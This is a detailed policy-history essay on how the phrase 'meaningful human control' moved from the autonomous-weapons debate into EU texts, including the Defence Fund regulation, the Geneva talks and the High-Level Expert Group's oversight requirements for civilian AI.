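The Parliament's resolutions open with a list of texts, each introduced by "having regard to". The EPP's draft and the one by Bütikofer and colleagues share several items, including the 2014 drones resolution, a 2013 study on drones and robots in warfare, and the EU's statements to the CCW's expert group. Only Bütikofer and colleagues listed an April 2013 report by the UN rapporteur Christof Heyns, statements by the Red Cross, open letters from AI researchers and company founders, and the campaign against killer robots, naming Article 36 as one of its supporters.

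The Greens therefore knew the organisation that had invented the phrase and said so in their draft. Neither group cited the EGE, although the EGE had addressed its statement on the same weapons to the same institutions.

The list in the adopted text comes more from the Greens than from the EPP. *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), by CHAI, an AI research centre in Berkeley, quotes its reference to the open letters and to a newer pledge by 240 technology organisations and 3,089 individuals. The University of Pretoria, where Heyns taught law, reports in *UP law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018) that the list also includes his research. No account of the resolution mentions the EGE among its sources. If the Parliament took "meaningful human control" from anyone in particular, the phrase most likely came from the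 campaigners, and probably not through the Commission's ethics panel.

On 13 March 2018, four days after the EGE published its statement, the Parliament adopted a negotiating position on a defence industry programme. Both drafts list that position among the Parliament's earlier texts on the subject. Four days is too short for the statement to have prompted a negotiating position on a law.

The EESC is more likely than the EGE to have influenced the resolution. The Greens cited its opinion of 31 May 2017, which called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI and supported a ban on autonomous weapons. This citation very probably remained in the adopted text, along with the Greens' other sources. The opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explained in the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* that she wanted an approach "where machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines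 at all times", and where people also decide if, when and how to use AI in daily life. She was discussing AI in society at large. Here the Greens used an opinion on mostly civilian AI to support a demand about weapons, which is the reverse of the route from weapons to civilian software.

### Mogherini's separation of weapons from civilian research

Federica Mogherini, then the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, addressed the Parliament the day before the vote. *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), published by her diplomatic service, the EEAS, summarises the EU's position. The EU held that international law applies to all weapons, and that humans must decide on the use of lethal force, exert control over the weapons they use and remain accountable. It considered the CCW the right place to discuss regulation. It also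 held that, because the technology has both military and civilian uses, policy measures "should not hamper civilian research", including research on AI.

The service added that the resolution reflected this position. The two agree on human control and international law, but the four points do not include the Parliament's demand for a treaty banning the weapons. They also refer to control without calling it "meaningful".

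Mogherini's last point resembles the CCW experts' August 2018 principle protecting peaceful uses. She told the members that researchers must be free to work "knowing that their discoveries will not be used to harm innocent people". On this view, a rule on weapons makes civilian research safer to pursue, and there is no reason to extend it to the research itself. The EGE had started from the same fact, that military and civilian software are much alike, but had concluded that both need human control. Mogherini's conclusion seems better supported for research, but it doesn't settle what should happen once somebody uses the results to make decisions about people, which was the EGE's concern.

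Mogherini's own service linked civilian AI policy to weapons when it described the Commission's April 2018 communication on AI as the EU's first step in dealing with doubts about AI in weapons. In June 2018 she also convened a Global Tech Panel, whose members included AI experts who were outspoken about autonomous weapons. The panel gave people a chance to take part in both debates and carry arguments between them, but nothing in her account shows that any wording was carried over.

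The governments she represented disagreed widely. According to Stop Killer Robots, in September 2018 Austria wanted to negotiate a treaty on meaningful human control over critical functions, Ireland thought negotiations were premature, and Italy believed existing rules could deal with the problem. Germany saw the declaration it had proposed with France as a step towards new law, while France saw it as the end goal. The Netherlands endorsed meaningful human control, but thought good programming before deployment was enough to achieve it.

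### The Defence Fund rule

The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development by defence companies and institutes from several countries. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €9.5 billion, a third of it for research. The Greens wanted none of this money to go into the "research and development of killer robots" (Greens/EFA, *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots*, 2018). In the September resolution, the Parliament recalled its March 2018 position on the defence industry programme and said it was willing to take a similar one on the Fund. It had real power over the Fund's rules because it adopts such laws jointly with the Council.

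The resulting rule is Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 29 April 2021. It excludes from funding projects to develop products that applicable international law prohibits, as well as projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons that would strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions". Selection and engagement are what the Geneva debate called the critical functions.

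In *The European Defence Fund* (2024), Anna Turek calls the regulation the first legally binding international act that explicitly deals with autonomy in weapons. Turek is a data protection lawyer at the Parliament, writing in a personal capacity, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 edited the report. Her description is fair, but the rule applies only to the EU's own spending. A member state can still use national money to develop a weapon that the rule excludes from EU funding, and the regulation expressly leaves arms exports to the member states.

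The rule is also narrower than the resolution. The Parliament had demanded a common position that "ensures" meaningful control, while the regulation requires only that such control be *possible*. Suppose a drone has one mode in which an operator approves each strike and another in which it selects and attacks targets on its own. Read literally, the rule leaves this drone eligible even if the army that buys it never uses the first mode. The rule would exclude a drone designed to lose its radio link and then hunt for people.

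The rule covers only strikes against humans, which excludes another large group of weapons. A system that shoots down incoming missiles or uncrewed drones can receive funding however autonomous it is. The rule is less clear about weapons that attack tanks, since there are people inside. A sensor-fused munition detects the heat of a tank's engine and kills the crew, and a lawyer could plausibly call that a strike on a vehicle or on humans.

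The regulation also expressly exempts "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". This could cover only defences against autonomous weapons, or defences against attacks of any kind. The EPP's motion had similarly said that weapons protecting troops and populations from missiles, munitions and aircraft are not autonomous weapons in the relevant sense. But the motion added that human operators should decide whether to fire at an aircraft with people on board. The regulation's exception does not include that condition.

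The lawmakers did not define "meaningful human control" in the Defence Fund regulation. They defined 24 terms, including "control", but that term means a decisive influence over a company and is used to prevent foreign-owned firms from receiving money without safeguards. They amended the regulation in 2024 and again in December 2025, when they opened the Fund to Ukraine, but did not change the weapons rule.

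In the same month that the EU adopted this rule, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which excludes military systems and uses the term "human oversight" for civilian ones. The phrase "meaningful human control" was available to the Commission's drafters, since it was in a law the EU was just completing. They may have avoided it because of its military associations, or because they were working from different documents. The difference in wording at least shows that "meaningful human control" did not replace the EU's other terms when it entered binding law.

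### How the Commission checks a project

Each consortium that applies to the Fund first writes an ethics self-assessment, which the Commission uses to screen the proposal before signing a funding agreement. If the screening finds serious ethical issues, a fuller ethics assessment can follow. Independent experts help with both, and some must have recognised expertise in defence ethics. The Commission finds these experts through calls addressed to defence ministries and their agencies, other government bodies, research institutes and others.

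The Commission must reject a proposal that it considers ethically unacceptable. If it accepts a sensitive one, the funding agreement must state the conditions for the work. Applicants must also supply the information needed to judge their eligibility, and must report later changes that could put that eligibility in doubt. If a project began with an operator approving each strike and then dropped the operator, that would seem to be such a change.

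The weak point of the weapons rule is the self-assessment. A company that considers its targeting software controllable has little reason to flag it, and because "meaningful" human control is undefined, the company is not obviously wrong. ENAAT (2025), a network of campaigners against the arms trade, calls these assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It reports that the European Ombudsman and several members of the Parliament have repeatedly complained about the secrecy of the ethics checks, although the regulation requires the Commission to make them as transparent as possible.

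ENAAT also finds it suspicious that the Commission did not use the EU's general financial rules to exclude any company from the 2021 call. By itself this shows little, because the applicants may all have been eligible, and those rules concern the companies, whereas Article 10(6) concerns what they develop. An outsider would need to know which proposals raised the question of human control, and how the experts answered it, to judge whether the weapons rule works.

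### European governments in the Geneva talks of 2026

By late 2026 several governments had come to support the Parliament's demand for negotiations. In 2018 Ireland had thought negotiations premature, Italy had seen no need for new law, and France had wanted only a declaration. On 22 October 2026, Ireland led a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, in asking the CCW's review conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, the plan was to hold three sessions in Geneva in 2027, totalling 25 days, and produce a draft protocol by the end of that year.

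Austria, Belgium and Ireland were also among seven countries that led a push for a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Britain, no longer an EU member, did not support the Irish statement. The United States preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with humanitarian law.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text then weakened. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and delegates were arguing over whether a new instrument should create rules or mainly "clarify" and "codify" existing ones. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what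 that would be.

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions", and an hour and a half later both had been removed. The states adopted the version without them, so either Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules in the CCW. The expert group's September report had already lost much of its content in a similar way, and according to the Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

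Agreeing to negotiate would not have settled what human control means, either. Europeans have used "meaningful" in different ways, which supports the complaint that the word is too vague. The EPP took it to mean that an operator can call off an attack. In 2018 the Dutch government took it to mean good programming before the weapon leaves the base, while the Parliament wanted control during deployment as well. All of them could say that they supported meaningful human control. *Keeping Control* (2021), a survey of European positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that states don't even use the same definition of the weapons.

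UNIDIR's comparison with undefined terms in the laws of war works for terms that courts and military lawyers have had decades to interpret. It is less convincing for the Defence Fund, where officials must decide whether a particular project is eligible before they sign the agreement, with no body of decisions to guide them.

A ban agreed in Geneva could have extended to the Fund without any amendment, because Article 10(6) excludes whatever applicable international law prohibits. Under the regulation's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, eligibility should follow developments in international law. But the CCW talks will now continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), after the current Fund ends on 31 December 2027. If the EU wants a similar restriction in whatever follows the Fund, it will probably have to choose the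 wording before the talks finish.

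## How autonomous weapons entered the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines

The HLEG wrote its ethics guidelines for civilian AI but included a passage on lethal autonomous weapons. By the time the group published its first draft in December 2018, its members knew both the EGE's statement and the Parliament's resolution. They took the weapons passage from the resolution, in places word for word, and used the EGE's work elsewhere.

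### The EGE's presentation to the group

The Commission published its call for experts on 9 March 2018, the same day as the EGE's statement. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the HLEG for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that an EGE representative presented the statement to the experts at their first meeting in June 2018. She calls it the group's first theoretical input and says its members continued to build on it. The HLEG therefore encountered a text that extended meaningful human control from weapons to cars and medical software.

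It is less clear whether the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) adopted the EGE's language of "meaningful human control". The HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) credits the EGE with its nine principles but then follows a different project, AI4People, which had condensed those nine and 36 others into four and added a fifth. None of the EGE's nine principles used the phrase "meaningful human control", so it could not have reached the HLEG's list this way. The HLEG's principle of autonomy concerns the people affected by AI systems, who should know when they are dealing with one and be able to opt out.

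At least one member, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was still using the statement at the end of the drafting. In slides dated 19 March, he quoted its warning about "ethics shopping", in which developers move their work to regions with lower ethical standards (Metzinger, 2019). He was also one of the two members responsible for the group's list of prohibited uses.

### The weapons passage in the December draft

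The draft lists five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, mass scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and longer-term risks such as artificial consciousness. Section 5.4, on weapons, is one paragraph long and closely follows the Parliament's resolution.

| Subject | The Parliament, September 2018 | The HLEG's draft, December 2018 |
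|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets | Weapons that "can operate without meaningful human control" over the same functions |
| Examples | Missiles capable of selective targeting; learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight | The same two examples |
| Responsibility | Humans remain accountable for decisions over life and death | Humans "are, and must remain, responsible and accountable for all casualties" |
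| Political demand | A common position of EU governments, and talks on a binding instrument prohibiting the weapons | "A common legally binding position" on human control, oversight and accountability |

The HLEG's definition shares fourteen consecutive words with the Parliament's, from "without" to "targets", and the experts cited the resolution by number in a footnote. The shared wording and the citation leave little doubt that the phrase "meaningful human control" entered the HLEG's draft through the Parliament. The experts did not repeat the EGE's mistaken claim that a majority of the CCW's parties had endorsed the principle, and nothing in the paragraph suggests that they consulted the EGE's remarks on weapons.

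The High-Level Expert Group changed parts of the European Parliament's wording, perhaps without meaning to. The Parliament defined autonomous weapons by their lack of meaningful control, whereas the experts wrote that such weapons "can" operate without it. The experts' wording is broader because it also covers weapons that can work with or without supervision. The experts also seem to have merged the Parliament's two political demands into a single "legally binding position", and they left out the word "prohibiting".

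The group nevertheless wrote that it "stands with, and looks to support" the resolution, and so endorsed a ban without mentioning one. Just before this, it noted that in armed conflict autonomous weapons "can reduce collateral damage, e.g. saving selectively children". The two statements don't strictly contradict, since someone can support a ban and accept that it would give up some benefit. But the experts gave no source for the benefit and did not weigh it against the arms race they had just warned about. A weapon could spare children only if it reliably recognised them, an ability of the kind that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted in existing machines. The remark about collateral damage reads like a concession to a member who disagreed with the rest of the paragraph, though there is no record of who asked for it.

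The members opened the list with a note that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raised concerns, and they asked the public for comments. It is odd that they then declared support for a resolution in the same list.

The weapons passage, section 5.4, also differs from its neighbours because it contains no instructions for the guidelines' intended readers. In the neighbouring passages, the experts told developers to make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, and to build an opt-out into systems that score citizens. On weapons, they described a danger, referred to the politicians who were dealing with it, and reported what the Parliament wanted.

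### The consultation and the final text

The consultation lasted six weeks, and more than 500 people and organisations sent comments. The group also met representatives of the member states on 22 January 2019. It published the final guidelines on 8 April, together with a document summarising the comments and its response to them.

Smuha does not mention weapons among the disputes she describes. The worst, by her account, was over artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and over machines that make moral judgements of their own. The commenters were as divided on these as the experts, who argued about them until the last hour of their last meeting. Some commenters found the draft too negative about AI and others found it too optimistic. They agreed more widely that the group should explain what to do when principles conflict, and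 that it had confused ethics with law. The experts added a section on trade-offs and set up a small legal task force to review the text.

That silence is only weak evidence that the weapons passage was uncontroversial, since Smuha was summarising hundreds of comments in a few paragraphs. But it fits what members have otherwise said about the drafting. In their accounts, the most bitter arguments were about machine consciousness and superintelligence.

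Autonomous weapons stayed in the final text. Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI “unimaginable”, says EU think tank* listed them that week among the risks the group had identified, along with tracking people and scoring them without their knowledge. In December, the critical concerns had come at the end of the first chapter, directly after the ethical principles. In April, the experts moved them to a last section, after the practical checklist for developers, and paired them with examples of the good AI could do. They also reduced the entry on longer-term risks to a footnote, which stated that "many others" in the group considered those risks unrealistic.

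The new section on trade-offs partly made up for the weaker position of the concerns. The group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other interests. It added that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not proceed with the system in that form. This amounts to a prohibition, but the group did not list the systems it covers and left each developer to work out whether a product fell under it.

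### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger objected publicly as soon as the guidelines appeared. His article in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* is quoted at length in sources including *Re: Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022), a thread on the Italian mailing list Nexa. He wrote that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, had spent months drawing up "Red Lines", non-negotiable limits on the use of AI in Europe. The use of lethal autonomous weapons was "an obvious item on our list", as was the state's scoring of citizens. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, then asked him "in a gentle voice" whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Metzinger wrote that many industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing "Red Lines" as well. Three of the items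 disappeared and the others were "watered down" into critical concerns.

The group's composition makes the charge easy to believe. According to Metzinger's slides, 23 of the 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta include lobbying associations and count 26 industry representatives, half the group. They report that three members had links to the software company SAP, including the chair, who sat on its supervisory board. Airbus, which also builds military aircraft, had a seat too, but Klöver and Fanta do not report that it tried to change the passage on weapons.

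Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the expert group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives had played down the risks of AI. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final guidelines, shared his disappointment.

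Later accounts simplified the story. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) attributes the removal of the red lines to industry representatives alone, although Metzinger had also blamed members from outside industry. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) treats the change of label for weapons and social scoring as an example of ethics serving to legitimise large technology companies.

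The published texts confirm only part of this. The heading "critical concerns" was already in the December draft, so the members had settled on the milder label before the consultation began. Seeing how the passage on weapons read as a red line would require the group's internal drafts.

Accounts differ on what the red line would have forbidden. In his article Metzinger referred to the *use* of autonomous weapons, but Klöver and Fanta describe the item as *research* on them. Only armed forces use such weapons, and voluntary guidelines for developers could not have bound them. A red line against research would have applied to the companies and universities that the guidelines did address, some of which were represented in the group. The group therefore gave up something of practical importance if the proposal covered research, but the loss was mostly symbolic if it covered only use, because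 the draft already supported the Parliament's resolution.

Smuha answered the charge of "ethics-washing" (using ethics to put off regulation) without naming Metzinger. She argued that because the group adopted its documents by consensus, no camp could impose its views on the others. On the most controversial points, members often did not split into industry, academia and civil society. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, and none did. She also pointed out that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so it was unfair to blame the experts for producing them.

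Her last point is right, but a consensus rule that stops industry from imposing its wording also makes it hard for anyone else to impose a prohibition, which usually benefits those who want the weaker text. The CCW has had the same problem with autonomous weapons for a decade. The HLEG was somewhat less constrained, since its rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but the experts never used that option for the guidelines.

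The absence of dissent proves little about the red lines, though it is a fair point against Metzinger, and according to the Nexa thread another member, O'Sullivan, made it against him on social media. Someone who thought the guidelines were flawed but still better than any others would have good reason to sign and then complain. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes Metzinger calling the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on its subject.

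A member of the group who signs only as "s." replied more sharply in the same thread. As "s." recalls it, Metzinger's red lines had been about superintelligence and conscious machines, which almost nobody else in the group took seriously. By this account, the members cut two pages on these subjects and kept a footnote, and "s." phoned around on a Saturday morning to have "science fiction" changed to "unrealistic". "s." also remembers the members choosing to take a position on autonomous weapons, rather than being pressed to keep quiet, even though defence was outside the Commission's remit and therefore the group's.

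"s." wrote this more than three years later and remembered it incompletely, since Klöver and Fanta reported in 2019 that weapons had been on Metzinger's list. Still, the two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. The three items that Metzinger said had disappeared may well have been the draft's three long-term examples (artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general intelligence), though he did not name them in the quoted passage. Weapons would then be among the items that survived in a weaker form. The most likely reading is that most members were willing to condemn autonomous weapons but not to call anything non-negotiable.

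Metzinger concluded that only the next Commission could realistically set red lines. The HLEG moved somewhat closer to his position in June 2019, when it recommended that the EU explore binding rules for the critical concerns. But after the Commission published its white paper on AI, Metzinger and fellow member Coeckelbergh asked in a newspaper article, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, whether the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf.

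### Weapons and oversight in separate chapters

In both the December and April versions, the HLEG's demand for human oversight of civilian AI was in a different part of the document from the passage on autonomous weapons. In December, oversight was the fourth of ten requirements in the second chapter, and the experts wrote that they had derived all ten from the rights, principles and values in the first chapter. The first chapter also contained the critical concerns, but as examples of what might violate those principles, not as a source for the requirements. The text on oversight mentions neither weapons nor meaningful human control. By April the group had reduced the ten requirements to seven and made oversight part of the first requirement. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary of the final text, describes all seven without mentioning weapons.

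The draft uses the word "oversight" for both weapons and civilian systems, three pages apart. In the weapons passage, the experts use it to describe what the Parliament wanted. The people who chose the term for civilian systems had therefore certainly seen it in a military context, but this proves little because the word is so common. The same draft also included "meaningful human control", with a definition of what humans should control, but they used that phrase only for weapons.

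## The "human agency and oversight" requirement and its three forms of oversight

The HLEG asked for "human oversight" of civilian AI and first tried to define it in December 2018, when it said the amount and kind of oversight should depend on the system. In its second attempt, in April 2019, it named three forms: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. People arguing about autonomous weapons had used the first two terms for years, but the HLEG gave them looser meanings. "Human-in-command" very probably came from the EESC, which had used it mainly about work and daily life.

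### Two kinds of autonomy in the December draft

The draft's fourth requirement, "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", is about the autonomy of machines. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote that the right level of governance depends on where people use a system and how strongly it affects individuals or society. Systems with more impact need more or earlier human intervention. The requirement gives a concrete power only to users, who must be free to depart from what a system recommends or decides, particularly at work.

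In a footnote, the experts sorted AI systems into five levels of autonomy. At level one, a program only reacts to inputs in ways its developer has fixed, and the developer is responsible for its behaviour. A level-four system has "operational autonomy", meaning it receives goals and makes its own plans for reaching them. Level five would require moral judgement, and a legal framework and international conventions seemed necessary to the experts at that level. The scale gives no guidance on who should oversee these systems or how.

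The sixth requirement is about people's autonomy. The experts worried about "extreme" personalisation and manipulative nudging. Recommender systems, navigation systems and virtual coaches should help users follow their own preferences and limit their own intervention. An earlier footnote on the principle of autonomy adds a right for workers to decide, individually and together, how AI operates in their workplace.

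The draft therefore used "autonomy" for both a machine's independence and a person's self-determination. The EGE had objected to this double use nine months earlier, when it called the word a misnomer when applied to machines.

The draft's checklist for developers was more specific than the requirements. It included questions on whether people could take control at each stage if needed, whether a self-learning system had a "stop button", and who in the organisation verified that its systems stayed under human responsibility.

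### The merged requirement of April 2019

In the final guidelines, the experts combined the two requirements into "human agency and oversight" and placed it first of seven. The merged requirement has three parts. Before building a system that might endanger fundamental rights, developers should assess its effect on them. Users should understand a system well enough to deal with it and, where possible, challenge it, and they should be safe from hidden manipulation. The last part defines the three forms of oversight and requires that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight within their mandate.

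The experts removed the autonomy of machines from the heading and dropped the five levels entirely. The EGE would presumably have approved, but no document shows that its objection was the reason. One trace of the old heading remains in the April checklist, in a question about remedying problems with "governing AI autonomy".

One change weakened the requirement. The December draft required that users be free to deviate from a system's decision, while the April version made the ability to override a decision something that human-in-command oversight *can* include. A caseworker who disagreed with the software could therefore override it only if the employer had chosen to allow that. The experts may not have intended this, since they were condensing two requirements into one, but the draft was clearer about the person using the system.

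The European Commission's web summary lists the three forms without defining them. Anyone who read only the summary would have assumed the terms had their usual meanings, which differ from the HLEG's.

### In the loop and on the loop

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic had defined the loop terms for weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), one of the founding texts of the campaign against autonomous weapons. The report distinguished three kinds of robot by how much a human takes part in selecting and attacking targets.

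| | Human Rights Watch on weapons, 2012 | The HLEG on civilian AI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The robot selects and attacks targets only on a human command | Humans can intervene in every decision cycle |
| On the loop | The robot selects and attacks targets under the oversight of an operator who can override it | Humans can intervene during design and monitor the operation |
| Third category | Out of the loop: the robot acts without human input or interaction | In command: humans oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it |

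American military usage was similar. In a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force expected people to be increasingly "on the loop", monitoring how machines carry out certain decisions. The Pentagon's 2012 directive has a category of "human-supervised" autonomous weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. In both documents, as in the campaigners' report, the person on the loop watches a running system, and the directive and the campaigners' report add that this person can stop it.

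The HLEG's definition of on-the-loop oversight includes human intervention during the design cycle and monitoring during operation, but not the power to stop the system. A drone would satisfy this definition if engineers had chosen and tested its target profile and operators watched its camera feed, even if the operators had no link through which to call off an attack. Human Rights Watch would class the same drone as out of the loop, since it counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

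The HLEG's in-the-loop oversight is also looser than the campaigners' version, in which the machine waits for a command. The HLEG requires only a *capability* to intervene in each decision cycle so, read literally, the machine may go ahead if nobody intervenes. This is closer to what Human Rights Watch called "on the loop". The experts may have meant that a human should approve each decision, but they did not write that.

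The guidelines still provide for some live intervention. The checklist includes a question about a stop button, and the robustness requirement calls for a fallback plan, under which a system that runs into problems may ask a human operator before continuing. But a developer who relied only on the definition of on-the-loop oversight could reasonably conclude that nobody needs to be able to stop the system.

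The experts added that in-the-loop oversight is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". They gave no reasons, but examples are easy to find. A bank's software screens card payments too quickly for anyone to check each one, an emergency brake would be useless if a person had to approve it first, and few people would want an employee to read every message that a spam filter examines. For weapons, Article 36 had demanded this kind of control, with a human decision about each attack. The HLEG therefore rejected the central element of the original demand for meaningful human control as a general rule for civilian software.

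The shared terms are only moderate evidence of borrowing from the weapons debate, and any borrowing extended to little more than the names. Engineers used the phrase "human in the loop" long before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons. "On the loop" is more distinctive, and its military uses are a decade older than the guidelines, but the experts cited no source and changed its meaning. They also left out "out of the loop", the category that most worried the campaigners.

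The idea that people can exercise control at the design stage is closer to the theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who did not require a person to be near the action in time or space. The theory could have reached the HLEG through the EGE's presentation to its members, or through one member, Aimee van Wynsberghe, who was at TU Delft, as both philosophers were. But designing systems for human control is also ordinary engineering practice, and the requirement does not mention reasons, tracking or tracing.

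Some readers made the connection to the military themselves. A commentary on MercatorNet illustrated all three forms with combat pilots in northern Virginia who fly drones in Afghanistan. A pilot who fires a missile is in the loop but not in command in the HLEG's sense, because the pilot does not decide whether the armed forces use drones at all.

### The EESC and human-in-command

The EESC wrote its May 2017 opinion on AI on its own initiative and adopted it by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer, belonged to the committee's Workers' Group. The Polish version, EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), lists eleven areas in which AI creates problems for society, including ethics, work, education, warfare and superintelligence.

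"Human-in-command" appears four times. As a general recommendation, it means developing AI responsibly and safely while people keep the control over machines that Muller called for. The EESC repeats this recommendation in its passage on superintelligence, just after mentioning experts who want a "kill switch" for systems that escape control.

In the passages on work and education, the meaning is different. The committee describes people and machines working as a team, and considers it essential that employees help to develop such systems. Otherwise the systems may not be useful, and workers may lose their autonomy, control and enjoyment of the job. The committee was responding to software that already assigned work without human intervention and gave employers new ways to monitor workers. It also says people should learn from an early age to work with AI, so that they can keep this control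 later.

Muller's "if, when and how" applied to more than work and technical control. The EESC reported that she wanted society to decide whether machines should provide care or make medical decisions, and whether to accept AI that may put safety, privacy or autonomy at risk. A stop button doesn't help with these questions because they arise before anyone switches the machine on.

The opinion deals with autonomous weapons separately, under warfare. The EESC backed the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban, but added more cautiously that a ban deserves serious examination. It welcomed the planned expert talks in the CCW and wanted them to cover AI in cyberwarfare as well. It did not use "human-in-command" in this passage or argue that civilian AI needs human control because weapons do. Although the EESC sympathised with the campaign for a ban, its term for civilian oversight seems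 to have come from its concern for workers.

Translation could easily hide this distinction. The Polish version explains "human-in-command" as an approach based on *ludzka kontrola*, "human control", and keeps the English term in brackets. Polish readers therefore saw the usual phrase from the weapons debate, although the English term suggests something broader.

Muller did not always use the term in the same way. *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, a June 2018 news report (Solal, 2018), describes two rules she proposed. Where the risk is high, a human should make the decision, possibly with a machine's help. Otherwise a machine may decide, but only if a human can explain the reasons for its decision, which was what she now meant by a human being "in command". She also said the Commission had taken up almost all of her suggestions in its April 2018 communication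 on AI.

Muller joined the HLEG that same month. The group's December draft does not contain the term "human-in-command", although its footnote about workers deciding how AI operates is close to the EESC's idea. In January 2019, during the public consultation, the EESC (2019) published a position paper asking for a guaranteed human-in-command approach. It also wanted the HLEG's guidelines to require transparency when employers use AI to hire, assess or monitor people. The committee had also addressed recommendations to the HLEG in its work on AI and jobs. By April, the guidelines included the term "human-in-command".

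This is good evidence that the HLEG's term came from the EESC. The term is distinctive, one person worked on both texts, and the EESC was promoting the term while the experts were revising their draft. The HLEG's definition, which includes deciding "when and how" to use a system, also resembles Muller's wording. Those words alone could have come from either the EESC or the EGE, which had written "whether, when and how" in 2018, but the EGE did not speak of humans in command. No published record shows who proposed the term to the group.

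The HLEG changed the EESC's idea of human command. It kept the decision about whether to use a system and the concern for its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects. For the EESC, those in command included employees, who should help design the systems they work with, and society as a whole. The HLEG did not specify who should be in command, so under its definition that person could be just the manager who bought the software.

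### A benefits-fraud system under the three forms

In December the experts promised to adapt their checklist to four uses, including profiling and law enforcement, but the final guidelines contain only a general version. Much depends on the form of oversight. Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and buys software that looks for signs of fraud, flags 800 households a month and can suspend their payments.

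With a *human in the loop*, a caseworker can intervene in each case. If two caseworkers share the flagged cases over twenty working days, each has twenty files a day, or about twenty minutes per file. That is enough time to compare a payslip with an application, but probably not to telephone an employer. The rule for files they don't reach is just as important. If a caseworker must approve each suspension, households in the backlog keep receiving payments. If the software suspends payments unless a caseworker objects, some families in the backlog lose their money without anyone reading their file. Both rules fit the HLEG's definition, but only the first fits the one Human Rights Watch used for weapons.

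With a *human on the loop*, officials do their main work before the launch. They might remove nationality from the data, set the score at which the software acts, and test it on old cases. Afterwards they monitor the results. If many suspensions of single parents are overturned on appeal, they can correct the next version. This protects later households but does not help a family the software wrongly flags today, because nobody reviews individual cases before the payments stop.

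With a *human in command*, the city council decides whether to use the software at all. It might let the software choose whose documents to check but never let it suspend a payment, which would make any mistake much less harmful. It could stop using the software while a data source is unreliable, or give caseworkers the right to overrule it. It should also consider wider effects, such as whether people in need will stop applying because they fear being accused.

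The city can combine all three forms, and probably should. A council that approves the software and never reviews it has little command over it, and will know little about the software's mistakes unless somebody monitors it. But none of the three forms gives the household any power. The experts left that to other parts of the guidelines, which cover the user's ability to challenge a system, the right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, and redress when things go wrong.

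### Less oversight, more testing

Human approval of every decision is often impractical, so the experts' rule in April was that, all other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

At the benefits office, for example, 80 households could lose money they are entitled to if 10 percent of the 800 monthly flags are wrong. Caseworkers who catch half of the mistakes reduce that number to 40. Without caseworkers, the city would have to cut the software's error rate to 5 percent to get the same result, and it would need extensive testing to confirm that it had.

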